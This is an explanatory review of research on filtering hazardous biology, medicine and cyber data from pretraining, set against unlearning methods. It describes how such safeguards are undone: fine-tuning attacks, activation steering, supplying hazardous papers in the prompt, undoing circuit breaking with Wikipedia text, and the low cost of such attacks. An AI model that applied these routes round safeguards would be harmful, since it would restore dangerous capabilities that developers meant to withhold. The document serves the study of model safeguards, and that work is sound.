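Tests of medical knowledge also show a large effect. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked how adults get botulism, a model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

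It is less clear whether token filtering is also more selective. Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of both filters on models of 521 million parameters and found that token filtering did less damage to biology for the same damage to medicine. *DETER* independently compared the filters on models of about a billion parameters, removing 20% of tokens with each. Token filtering raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 3.04 and to biology questions by 1.01, while document filtering raised them by 1.27 and 0.44. Token filtering did far more damage to medicine, but with both filters the increase for medicine was about three times the increase for biology. These figures suggest that token filtering's advantage may depend on the setup, but they don't refute the earlier result, because comparing the filters at equal medical loss is a fairer test.

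### What missed documents do to a filter

Even an excellent filter misses some text, and a small share of a huge corpus is a lot. Shilov and colleagues tested the effect by training models of up to 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They let a chosen percentage of the Spanish stories through the filter, with 1% amounting to about 7 million tokens. The models' loss on Spanish dropped quickly when the filter missed even a few stories. The filter had to catch every Spanish story to suppress Spanish as well as gradient masking, a training method that confines the unwanted knowledge to weights the developer can delete.

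Rathi and Radford found the same sensitivity when they flipped some of their classifier's labels at random. A few added errors weakened the filter considerably when the classifier was accurate, but made less difference when it was already poor. Their best classifier still disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens, so better labels would probably have made their filter stronger.

A developer with a mediocre classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text. This removes nearly all of the unwanted text and much harmless text, but a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what is left. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, stricter filters gave a better balance between medicine and other subjects as models grew, but they also made the models somewhat worse at everything. For token filtering, developers can also train the classifier on labels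 for whole sentences or documents, which are easier to produce than token labels. These classifiers were only slightly worse at finding medical tokens than those trained on token labels.

Researchers disagree about whether the documents a filter misses matter more in larger models. Shilov and colleagues expect that they do, because larger models learn more from each example. They cite experiments in which the number of malicious documents needed to corrupt a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of documents a filter misses, larger models would need more accurate filters. But it may not be, because attackers design malicious documents to affect a model, while a stray page on virology has no such purpose.

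The direct evidence so far points the other way. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew, even though the labels were imperfect. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trend, with the removal of viral proteins generally harming performance on viral tasks more in larger models. However, Rathi and Radford's largest model has only 1.8 billion parameters, and they warn that the trend could reverse once models are capable enough to learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses. A developer can look for early signs of a reversal by training pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, at several smaller sizes and checking whether the gap between them still grows with size.

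## Filtered and unlearned models compared directly

Developers have to filter data before the most expensive stage of training, so they need to know how much more protection filtering gives than unlearning. The fairest test is to attack a filtered model and an unlearned model in the same way, which at least five research groups have done. Most measured *recovery to parity*, the point at which an attacked model does as well on the forget subject as an unprotected model.

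| Experiment | Model and subject | Unlearning method | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters, hazardous biology | Circuit breaking on the unfiltered model | Fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology | Filtering resisted over ten times as much fine-tuning as post-training methods |
| O'Brien and colleagues | The same | The same | Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles | Circuit breaking soon failed; filtering was unaffected |
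| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million, biology | RMU | Fine-tuning on biology mixed with other articles | Parity after 13 million biology tokens for RMU and 85 or 92 million for two filters |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion, medicine | RMU | Fine-tuning on medical papers | Filtered models needed 1.5 to 13 times as many tokens as RMU |
| *DETER* | 1.03 billion, medicine | RMU on a filtered model | Fine-tuning on medical papers | Parity after 0.10 million tokens for filtering alone and 0.15 million with RMU added |
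| Lee, Foote and colleagues | 100 million, Korean | Training to copy the outputs of a model that never learned Korean | Fine-tuning on 8 million tokens of Korean | The unlearned model regained Korean much faster than the model trained without it |

Wherever filtering and unlearning were compared as alternatives, filtering took more fine-tuning to undo. How much more varies a great deal, partly because of how the researchers measured it.

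### Prompts, activations and fine-tuning on the 6.9-billion-parameter models

O'Brien and colleagues ran the widest range of attacks. They applied circuit breaking to their unfiltered model, with and without latent adversarial training, and compared the results with their filtered models. They chose circuit breaking because they read Che and colleagues' comparison as showing that it resisted tampering best, although tampering undid less of RMU's effect in that comparison. They left out TAR because it takes a lot of compute and damages the model.

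Before any attack, filtering and circuit breaking performed about equally. Circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores on the multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and filtering gave slightly lower scores on the cloze questions, where the model doesn't see the options. Circuit breaking was more resistant to prompts that included 16 solved questions, while filtering was more resistant on average to an automated search for text that would raise the model's score. If users can only write prompts, these results give a developer little reason to pay for a new pretraining run.

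The researchers also attacked the models by altering their activations as they ran, using a change tuned on 32 other questions. Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training resisted this attack best on multiple-choice questions, and filtering resisted it best on cloze questions. The attack worked surprisingly well on the filtered models in the multiple-choice format, given that altering activations can't supply facts a model never learned. Because it failed on the cloze questions, O'Brien and colleagues suspect it helped the models use general tricks for choosing between options.

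Fine-tuning produced a much clearer difference. The attack trained each model on two passes through WMDP's biology forget set, totaling 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. The test is demanding because the set includes papers that WMDP's question writers had used. O'Brien and colleagues ran the attack four times, twice changing all the weights and twice training only small added matrices. They conclude that filtering resists more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best post-training methods do.

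They then ran the same attack with Wikipedia articles in place of the biology papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. The unlearned model must therefore have kept much of that knowledge.

#### How close the filtered models came to parity

O'Brien and colleagues claim that their filtered models showed substantial resistance to an attack of 305 million tokens. That figure is the length of the attack, not the point at which the filtered models caught up, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites the experiment as showing that recovery takes up to 305 million tokens. The factor of ten likewise compares the full attack with the several hundred steps or fewer that had undone earlier safeguards, rather than comparing two recovery points.

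Their tests would also have made it hard to tell exactly when a model had recovered. On the 868 less guessable questions, the filtered models started only eight or nine points below the unfiltered one. With that many questions, each score has a margin of error of about three points, so a model that had regained two-thirds of that gap could look fully recovered.

The number of tokens a filtered model needs to reach parity also depends on which unfiltered model it is compared with. Training on biology papers improves an unfiltered model too, so a filtered model could match the original unfiltered model and still be behind one that had received the same training. The experiments that count tokens to parity all use the easier target, an unfiltered model without fine-tuning.

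### Counting tokens to parity

Shilov and colleagues trained their models on English Wikipedia, then tried to restore the missing biology with an attack that used equal parts biology text and other articles. The model unlearned with RMU reached parity after 50 steps, or 13 million biology tokens. The model trained without biology articles took 325 steps, and the one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science articles took 350.

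The filtered models therefore needed 6.5 to 7 times as much biology training as the unlearned one. These ratios may be imprecise, because all three step counts are multiples of 25. If the researchers checked the models only every 25 steps, RMU could have failed any time after step 25, and the ratio for the narrower filter could be anywhere between 6 and 13.

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, or about 137 million tokens. The model with the narrower filter needed about three-fifths of that to catch up, so it was learning much of the subject from scratch. The RMU model needed 13 million tokens, less than a tenth of the biology text.

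Rathi and Radford measured recovery by how well a model predicted medical papers from the PubMed database. For each model they used the learning rate that reached parity in the fewest steps, so the attacker was well prepared. At 1.8 billion parameters, the number of tokens needed depended heavily on the type of filter:

| Filter | Tokens to parity, compared with RMU |
|---|---|
| Removing whole documents | 1.5 times as many |
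| Keeping medical words but not training the model to predict them | 3 times as many |
| Replacing medical words with a placeholder | 13 times as many |

Before fine-tuning, the RMU model had a much higher loss on medical text than any of the filtered models. That advantage disappeared almost as soon as fine-tuning began, whereas the filtered models' loss fell gradually. A high loss before an attack is therefore a poor predictor of how long the protection will last.

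#### RMU on top of a filter

*DETER* instead applies RMU to a model that has already gone through filtering, and finds that unlearning adds very little. Across four model sizes, the attacker needed between 1.34 and 1.47 times as many tokens with RMU as with filtering alone. The researchers had searched many settings for the most resistant version of RMU, and they let it damage general ability somewhat more than their own method, which suppresses medical knowledge during pretraining. Gradient ascent, SimNPO and circuit breaking were all less resistant than RMU.

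The gain is tiny in absolute terms. At 1.03 billion parameters, the filtered model reached parity after an average of about two and a half attack steps of 40,960 tokens each, and adding RMU delayed this by little more than one step. RMU also raised the loss on ordinary biology questions. Before the attack, that loss was 0.44 above the unfiltered model's with filtering alone and 1.13 above it with filtering and RMU.

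O'Brien and colleagues also combined the two approaches by applying circuit breaking to filtered models. The combination was better than filtering alone at resisting attacks that put solved examples in the prompt or altered the model's activations, but at most slightly better at resisting fine-tuning. Unlearning may therefore be worth adding to a filter to protect against prompt attacks, though neither experiment suggests that it makes an open-weight model much harder to retrain.

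### Why the ratios run from 1.5 to more than ten

Two of these experiments report a figure of 1.5, but with opposite meanings. Rathi and Radford's figure is how far document filtering beat RMU, which they apparently applied to an unfiltered model. *DETER* reports the extra resistance that RMU gives to a model that already has a filter. Both models in that comparison have the filter, so the *DETER* figure doesn't measure how much better filtering is than unlearning.

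The definition of recovery probably makes a larger difference. The models in *DETER* reached parity on PubMed text long before they could answer medical questions as well as the unfiltered model. The table shows this for the 521-million-parameter models. The last two columns give the loss on correct answers to medical questions relative to the unfiltered model, so zero means equal performance.

| Model | PubMed tokens to parity | Loss on medical answers before the attack | Loss at parity on PubMed text |
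|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.12 million | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| Token filtering | 0.18 million | +2.64 | +2.34 |
| Document filtering and RMU | 0.16 million | +5.35 | +1.63 |

By the usual measure the filtered model had recovered, but it was slightly worse at medical questions than before. A loss of 1.54 means that it gave each token of a correct answer only about a fifth of the probability that the unfiltered model did. The most likely explanation is that it had learned how PubMed papers are written. These models had trained on educational web pages, and the filter had raised the loss on PubMed text by only about 0.2, which a little training on the style of scientific papers could reverse.

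The last row shows that by the time the model reached parity, the attack had removed most of the loss that RMU added on medical answers. The attack hardly changed the filter's effect, and the model ended up about where filtering alone would have left it.

Rathi and Radford also trained their models on educational web pages and tested recovery on PubMed text, so the same problem may affect their ratio of 1.5. Shilov and colleagues largely avoided it because their models were trained and tested on Wikipedia, and so had no new style to learn. Their filtered models needed hundreds of times as many tokens as those in *DETER*.

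#### The filter, the subject and the size of the model

The type of filter clearly matters, since changing it alone raised Rathi and Radford's ratio from 1.5 to 13, but the size of its effect varies between experiments. Their figures imply that replacing medical tokens made a model almost nine times as hard to restore as removing documents did. In *DETER*, with a model a little over half the size, the advantage was only about twofold.

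One reason may be that the second experiment had a stricter document filter. Rathi and Radford set their thresholds to balance missed medical text against wrongly removed text. The document filter in *DETER* removed a fifth of all tokens and caught 99% of medical documents in a test, although more than half of the documents it removed weren't medical. With a balanced threshold, it would have missed 15% of medical documents. A token filter has less room to improve on a document filter that misses so little.

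The breadth of the subject removed could also affect the ratio, but there is little evidence. Someone restoring medicine to a model can build on the biology and chemistry that the filter left. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword filter removed a lot of ordinary virology along with the hazardous papers, so their attacker may have had to teach the model more of the background. Only Shilov and colleagues varied the filter's breadth while keeping everything else the same. Removing three neighbouring subjects as well as biology increased the training needed for recovery by just 8%.

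Model size doesn't explain the differences between experiments either, though it may matter a good deal within one experiment. Rathi and Radford found that filtering's lead over RMU grew with model size, but the much smaller Wikipedia models showed a lead of 6.5 or more, compared with 1.5 for document filtering at 1.8 billion parameters.

A developer can't apply any one of these ratios to another model. The evidence is consistent about the direction of the difference, and the cases where filtering looked weakest used a recovery test that a model could pass without regaining the knowledge.

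### The price of undoing a filter

A ratio of costs doesn't show whether an attacker can afford the attack. If undoing unlearning costs one dollar and undoing filtering costs ten, filtering is ten times as strong but still offers little protection against anyone with suitable data and skills.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimates that undoing O'Brien and colleagues' filter with such an attack would cost less than $100. Their four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, so a single run that changes all the weights would take nearly 10 chip-hours, or about $50 at $5 per chip-hour.

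A separate calculation gives almost the same answer. The number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model is roughly

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

For 6.86 billion parameters and 305 million tokens, this comes to about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. An H100 chip can perform at most 989 × 10¹² operations a second in the usual format, and training might use 34% of that. The attack would then take a little over 10 chip-hours. Pretraining the model took about 15,600 chip-hours, about 1,500 times as many.

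The estimate has the weakness described above, because it is the cost of the attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran, which may not have restored all the knowledge. If full recovery took ten times as much training, it would cost around $500, which many attackers could still afford.

#### Restoring viral proteins

The same study provides the clearest measurements of what full recovery requires, although it doesn't test unlearning. It uses protein language models, which are trained on proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the models learn to predict hidden amino acids in the chain. Biologists use them for tasks such as estimating how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers often release these models openly, and they are small compared with chatbots.

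The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without a filter. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the data. Without a filter, predictions about mutations in viral proteins improved by 0.196 on a correlation scale from the smallest model to the largest. Removing only the viral proteins themselves reduced that improvement to 0.071 but barely changed the improvement for other proteins, which was 0.232 without the filter and 0.231 with it.

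The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins. In the most expensive case, the 3-billion-parameter model matched the unfiltered one after 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, which cost $47 to $79. The range is wide because they tested that model at only four points during the attack. Recovering the ability to predict mutations took less than a third of the 20 hours.

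This recovery seems to have been genuine. After further training on measured effects of mutations, the recovered model scored within 0.001 of the unfiltered model on viral proteins it hadn't trained on, while the filtered model was 0.063 behind. Recovery also made the models slightly worse at predicting other proteins, but this loss was less than a tenth of the gain on viral ones.

The computation needed to undo filtering also varies by type of virus. In the model with 650 million parameters, restoring performance on human-infecting viruses took less than a sixth of the computation needed for the hardest group, which consisted of unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. An average over everything a filter removed could therefore overstate its protection where it matters most, on human-infecting viruses.

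#### Relative and absolute cost side by side

With the study's assumptions of 34% utilisation and $4 an hour, the other experiments can be compared on the same scale. The token counts below include any unrelated text in the attack.

| Attacked model | Training tokens | Time on one H100 | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia model with RMU, to parity | 26 million | 2 minutes | $0.13 |
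| Wikipedia model with the narrower filter, to parity | 170 million | 13 minutes | $0.86 |
| 1.03-billion-parameter model with a medical filter, to parity on PubMed text | 0.10 million | 2 seconds | Under $0.01 |
| 6.9-billion-parameter model with a biology filter, full attack | 305 million | 10 hours | $40 |
| 3-billion-parameter protein model with a virus filter, to parity | 0.8–1.3 billion | 12–20 hours | $47–79 |

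These estimates cover only computation, and very small models tend to use a chip less efficiently. The narrower Wikipedia filter was 6.5 times as hard to undo as RMU, but the estimated difference in price was about 70 cents. At 6.9 billion parameters, 300 steps of O'Brien and colleagues' attack would cost about $1.30, compared with $40 for the full attack.

If the number of tokens stayed the same, the cost of an attack would rise in proportion to the number of parameters, so attacking a model 100 times as large as O'Brien and colleagues' would cost about $4,000. That might deter a casual user but not a well-funded group.

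O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run a few thousand more. They expect suitable training text to be the real obstacle, and suggest that collecting it could take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert work. The price of under $100 applies only if the attacker already has the text. That is a reasonable assumption for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are public.

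Filtering has an advantage over the unlearning methods tested here because an attacker has to find a source for the missing knowledge, though the difference in compute may be small. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, with no hazardous material, was enough to undo circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

### Whether larger models are easier to restore

Rathi and Radford and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* both report that filtering removes more ability from larger models. Their results differ on whether filtering also becomes harder to undo as models grow, which would make it much more useful than if it became easier to undo. Rathi and Radford found that recovering the ability took less fine-tuning in larger models, as a share of pretraining computation, while the protein paper reports that this share grew with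 model size.

Much of the disagreement may arise because each group measured attacks as a share of pretraining but scaled pretraining differently. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on proportionally more text, which is the most efficient use of computation. The protein researchers trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens. If an attack needs a fixed number of tokens, its share of pretraining falls as models grow in Rathi and Radford's design but stays constant in the protein study.

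*DETER* shows how large this effect can be. Its models followed the first design, with 20 pretraining tokens per parameter.

| Document-filtered model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens to parity | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 2.3 billion | 0.13 million | 0.006% |
| 1.03 billion parameters | 20.6 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |

The share fell more than tenfold, although the number of tokens hardly changed, so by that measure the larger model was far easier to restore. It was harder to restore when measured by the attacker's computation, which rose about sevenfold because each token takes more computation to process in a larger model.

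The denominator doesn't fully explain the result, because larger protein models also needed more tokens. The researchers had expected them to need fewer, since larger models learn more from each example. The larger models did improve faster, but filtering had left them so much further behind that they still needed more tokens.

The evidence for this is better at some sizes than at others. Converting the reported computation back into tokens gives the following ranges for the strictest filter:

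| Protein model | Tokens to parity | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters | 0.26–0.39 billion | 0.08–0.12% |
| 650 million parameters | 0.92–1.05 billion | 0.29–0.33% |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.79–1.31 billion | 0.25–0.42% |

The share clearly rose between the first two sizes. The ranges for the last two overlap, so the share may have risen, stayed level or fallen between them. Each model also comes from a single training run.

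If the protein researchers had given larger models proportionally more pretraining data, the amount would have grown twentyfold between the smallest and largest models in this table. The number of tokens needed for recovery grew only two- to fivefold, so it would probably have fallen as a share of pretraining tokens, as it did for Rathi and Radford. But the filter's effect was still growing when pretraining ended, so the larger models might have needed more tokens to recover if they had trained for longer.

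For someone deciding whether to release a model, the absolute cost of restoring the knowledge is a better guide to who could do it than the cost as a share of pretraining. The absolute cost rose with model size in both the protein models and the models in *DETER*. The share is useful for comparing the cost of restoring a filtered model with that of training a new one. When the share falls, an attacker saves proportionally more by downloading someone else's filtered model, even as the absolute cost of restoring it rises.

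Unlearning does worse than filtering by this measure too. As models grew in Rathi and Radford's experiments, the share needed to undo RMU fell faster than the share needed to undo any of their filters. They expect the gap to keep widening, though their largest model has only 1.8 billion parameters.

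## What filtering leaves unprotected

Someone can get around a pretraining filter by fine-tuning the model, putting the missing text on a hazardous subject in the prompt, or letting the model search for it. Filtering may also protect less in subjects where the same skill serves both attack and defence, and it can't protect against a hazard that nobody recognised until the model was finished.

### Text supplied in the prompt

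O'Brien and colleagues tested how well their filtered models could use hazardous text that the models had never trained on. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from WMDP's forget set. An expert should be able to answer each question without the abstract, while a non-expert should find it hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The models get each question both without the abstract (*closed-book*) and with it (*open-book*).

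The filtered models did well on the open-book version of the test, where the prompt contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking blocked this attack because it disrupts the processing of any hazardous text, including text the user has pasted in.

No defence held when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the open-book test. Attackers with an open-weight model may therefore be able to skip the most demanding step, which is collecting the large body of training text needed to put the missing biology back into a filtered model. They could instead undo the circuit breaking, which would restore only the model's ability to use hazardous papers, and then supply the few papers relevant to their purpose. On the unfiltered model, a little fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles was enough to undo the circuit breaking.

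The open-book test probably overstates how useful a filtered model would be to such a person. The researchers wrote the questions to be trivial to answer with the abstract at hand, so a model can answer each one by looking up a single fact. Planning an experiment means combining many papers, noticing which of them are wrong and working out why a step failed. A model with no background in virology might do these things worse than one trained on the subject, even with access to the same papers.

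Circuit breaking also has a drawback that this test doesn't measure. A vaccine researcher who pasted in the same abstract and asked the same question would presumably get the same useless answer, which would count as a success on the test.

#### Agents that can search

An *agent* is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. If it can search, it can find the papers for the attacker. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this weakens filtering wherever the hazardous information is easy to find online. They add that the model probably gives the attacker little extra help there, because the attacker could search without the model.

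That reply is convincing for a chatbot that repeats a page it finds, but weaker for an agent that acts on the page. NIST, the US standards agency, describes tests in which models attacked a simulated corporate network along a 32-step path. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. A person with a search engine could read about each step but would still have to carry it out. The reply is stronger in biology, where people still do much of the practical work, but it weakens as agents take over more of the planning and troubleshooting.

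### Where harmful and useful skills overlap

Filtering works best when harmful and useful knowledge appear in different texts, but in cybersecurity they often appear in the same ones. A programmer trying to fix a flaw reads the same code, and reasons about it in much the same way, as one trying to exploit it. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities as closely intertwined as offensive hacking and defensive security.

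The Chinese company Moonshot AI filtered the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large model released in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company kept general coding skills but removed cyber-related data from the training text and from its reinforcement learning environments, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes.

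*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's reasons for doing so. The company had noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities with more training after pretraining. It traced the improvement to security material scattered through the general *mid-training* data (selected text used late in training, like O'Brien and colleagues' annealing data) and to security tasks among the reinforcement-learning exercises.

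To measure the effect, Moonshot tested the model on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software, including the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code that the model chose. A task counted as solved if one of three attempts succeeded. The score for the older Kimi K3 comes from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

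| Model | Score on the hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

Without the data removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth, so the released model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. Allowing three attempts makes the effect of the removal look somewhat smaller than it is. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, K3.1 Pro would solve about 54% of tasks on a single attempt without the removal and 43% with it.

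According to Maier, Moonshot AI removed data only from the later stages of training. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so its pretraining was already over, and whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining stayed in the weights. This case therefore doesn't show the limit of what pretraining data filtering can do in cybersecurity. Filtering from the start could matter a great deal, since Rathi and Radford's medical filter was far less effective when it started partway through training.

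The comparison with hazardous biology is also indirect, because O'Brien and colleagues tested small models on facts, while Moonshot tested whether a model with trillions of parameters could complete a piece of work. The modest effect could come from the overlap between attack and defence, the late start or the kind of test, and one experiment can't separate the three.

Moonshot's aim was also limited. AsiaOne reports that the company wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the overall frontier of hacking ability. Maier adds that Moonshot places K3.1 Pro behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

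The UK's AI Security Institute compared Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June 2026, on three new simulated networks with strengthened defences (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The two performed about equally, making K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach that level. In July the institute had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in offensive cyber tasks, and it thinks the gap has broadly held. Moonshot's data removal may have kept K3.1 Pro from catching up with closed models, but by November anyone could download a model as capable at these tasks as closed models had been in June.

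Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, particularly old systems that get little attention. Removing more data would have made the model less useful for that work by making it worse at recognising exploitable flaws.

### Working out what the filter removed

A capable model might reconstruct hazardous knowledge from text that the filter rightly kept. People originally derived all of it from more basic science, so in principle a model could too.

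Casper and colleagues leave open whether unsafe abilities could emerge in practice from data that has passed a filter. They cite research in which language models inferred general facts from pieces of information scattered across their training data. Rathi and Radford similarly note that their classifier finds text about medicine, which isn't exactly the same as the text that makes a model better at medicine. Some of the text that helps may contain no medical knowledge at all.

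Filtering should protect better against the recall of specific findings than against general problem-solving. Nobody can work out from a textbook which mutations appeared in a particular virus experiment, because the researchers themselves had to run the experiment to find out. Such facts resemble the historical dates in Deeb and Roger's relearning test, which are practically impossible to guess. But someone who understands how an operating system manages memory, and who can write and test code, already has most of what they need to discover a new kind of attack.

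The published results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out a whole scientific or engineering field can give durable protection, but that filtering out a niche topic within science has not. Models may infer the missing topic from related material, but a filter for a niche topic could also fail because it misses relevant documents. Casper and colleagues also cite a study by Wallace and others that found filtering ineffective in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. They suspect that results depend on the details of the filter.

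Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models showed no sign of reconstructing medicine. They failed medical exams, and their written answers included the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. But the models were small, and small models reason poorly about everything. To settle whether reasoning can recover filtered knowledge, researchers would need to filter a field from the pretraining data of a model that reasons well, then give the model a long time to think about questions in that field. Kimi K3.1 Pro can't be used for this test because nobody filtered its pretraining data.

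### Whether filtered models are harder to align

Developers usually want a filtered model to refuse hazardous questions as well as lack the answers. One reason is that a model may still answer questions it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly. When asked about dry lips, one of Rathi and Radford's models replied fluently that they can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. That answer wouldn't help an attacker, but it could harm an ordinary user who believes it.

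Some researchers worry that filtering makes refusals harder to teach, since a model may need to know what something is in order to decline it. Most of the evidence concerns toxic text, such as insults and hate speech. Rathi and Radford summarise two studies, one by Longpre and colleagues in 2024 and one by Li and colleagues in 2025 (not the group behind WMDP). Both found that a model trained on less toxic text can be harder to train to refuse toxic requests correctly. O'Brien and colleagues cite the Li study and another 2025 study, led by Maini. In both, some models trained on filtered data and then given safety training were less robust to certain prompt attacks than models given only the safety training.

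Rathi and Radford tested the same concern in medicine. They fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse commonly searched medical questions in one sentence and to answer general requests normally. They then tested the models on questions from both sources that weren't in the training data, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

| Pretraining filter | Refusals of medical questions | Refusals of general requests |
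|---|---|---|
| Medical tokens replaced with a placeholder | About twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Medical tokens kept, but not used as training targets | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | None |
| Whole documents removed | Only slightly more often than general requests | Nearly as often as medical questions |

Token removal made refusals easier to teach, and document filtering produced a model that could barely tell which questions to refuse.

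Their explanation is that refusal is easier for a filtered model to learn than it seems. A model that has never trained on medical words only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This doesn't work for toxicity, because the words in an insult also appear in harmless sentences that the model has trained on.

*Linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, could distinguish medical from non-medical text almost as well in filtered models as in the unfiltered model, and the small gap shrank as models grew. But in filtered models, the probes did poorly at distinguishing text on neurology from text on infectious disease. This is what one would expect if filtered models represent medical text mainly as unfamiliar, since both subjects are unfamiliar to them.

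The same explanation might account for the failure of document filtering. Many documents with only a few medical words stayed in the training data, so the model became only partly familiar with those words. Rathi and Radford didn't test this directly.

A filtered model can refuse a whole field but can't easily refuse one part of it and discuss another. That may be acceptable to a developer who removed all of virology, because the model can provide little useful information about any of it. It is a bigger drawback if the filtered field includes subjects on which users expect cautious help.

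O'Brien and colleagues reconcile the two sets of findings differently, by distinguishing *knowledge* from *propensities*. Knowledge, such as a laboratory technique, is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so a filter can keep it out. A propensity, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, needs no precise information and can emerge from almost any text. They suspect that exposure to bad examples helps models only with propensities. When they attacked the models from Maini's 2025 study, the versions trained on filtered data weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than the unfiltered ones, and attacks using prompts with worked examples also succeeded against them.

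The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that results about toxic text are a poor guide to filtering hazardous science. They also imply that filtering is the wrong way to make a model polite or unwilling to help criminals, which still requires refusal training. But the positive evidence covers only one subject, small models and plainly worded questions, so it doesn't show whether a filtered model would still refuse when someone tries to jailbreak it.

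### Adding false biology

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen their filter by teaching the model false information. They reasoned that confident false beliefs might make a model even harder to retrain than ignorance does. Researchers at Anthropic had already changed a model's beliefs on a smaller scale by training it on invented documents.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the papers in WMDP's biology forget set in two ways. The weaker version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The stronger version changed the text radically and repeatedly brought in high-school cell biology. The rewritten papers were then mixed into the annealing data.

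Training the filtered models on false documents seemed to slow relearning slightly during fine-tuning attacks, but the researchers found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. The training also often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology.

Text full of errors shouldn't teach correct facts, so the researchers looked for the cause in the test. They suspect that the biology-like text made the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary, which helped them exploit clues in the questions. This is plausible given how easily WMDP answers can be guessed. They also suspect that rewriting each paper separately produced thousands of unrelated errors rather than a coherent false picture that the model could adopt. A consistent set of falsehoods might work better, but someone would have to invent an alternative virology that all the papers agree on.

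### Hazards recognised after training

A developer can filter only what it has thought of in advance. If testers find a dangerous ability in a finished model, removing it by filtering means repeating the whole pretraining run.

Moonshot was in a similar position with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It observed the growth in hacking ability during post-training, when the base model already existed, and removed data from the later stages as a compromise to avoid starting again. This filtering couldn't affect Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had already released. Anyone with enough computing power for large-scale reinforcement learning could train that model on security tasks, and Moonshot's own unfiltered version shows how much hacking ability such training can produce.

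Developers can therefore respond fastest to a hazard found late by changing the finished model or adding safeguards around it. The developer of a closed model can block the subject with a filter on prompts and answers while it prepares something more lasting. It can then use refusal fine-tuning or unlearning, which took hours rather than months in the experiments on small models. Unlearning mostly suppresses the knowledge rather than removing it. If users can only write prompts, that may be enough until the next pretraining run, when the developer can add the subject to its data filter.

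An open-weight developer needs to find hazards before release, because the people most interested in a hazard have the least reason to switch to a corrected version published later.

Filtering pretraining data also can't protect against hazardous information in a paper published after training ends. The paper won't be in the model's weights with or without a filter, but an agent with a search tool can read it the day it appears.

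### Which safeguards fill which gaps

The other safeguards can cover some of these gaps, but mostly when the developer keeps the weights.

| Gap in filtering | What a closed developer can add | What an open-weight developer can add |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous text in the prompt or from a search | Input screening, restricted tools, circuit breaking | Circuit breaking, which lasts until someone fine-tunes the model |
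| Skills that serve both attack and defence | Identity checks and monitoring | A staged release, which only buys time |
| Fluent false answers about the filtered subject | Refusal training | Refusal training |
| Hazards found after training | A filter on prompts and answers at once, then refusal training or unlearning | Better protection in the next release |

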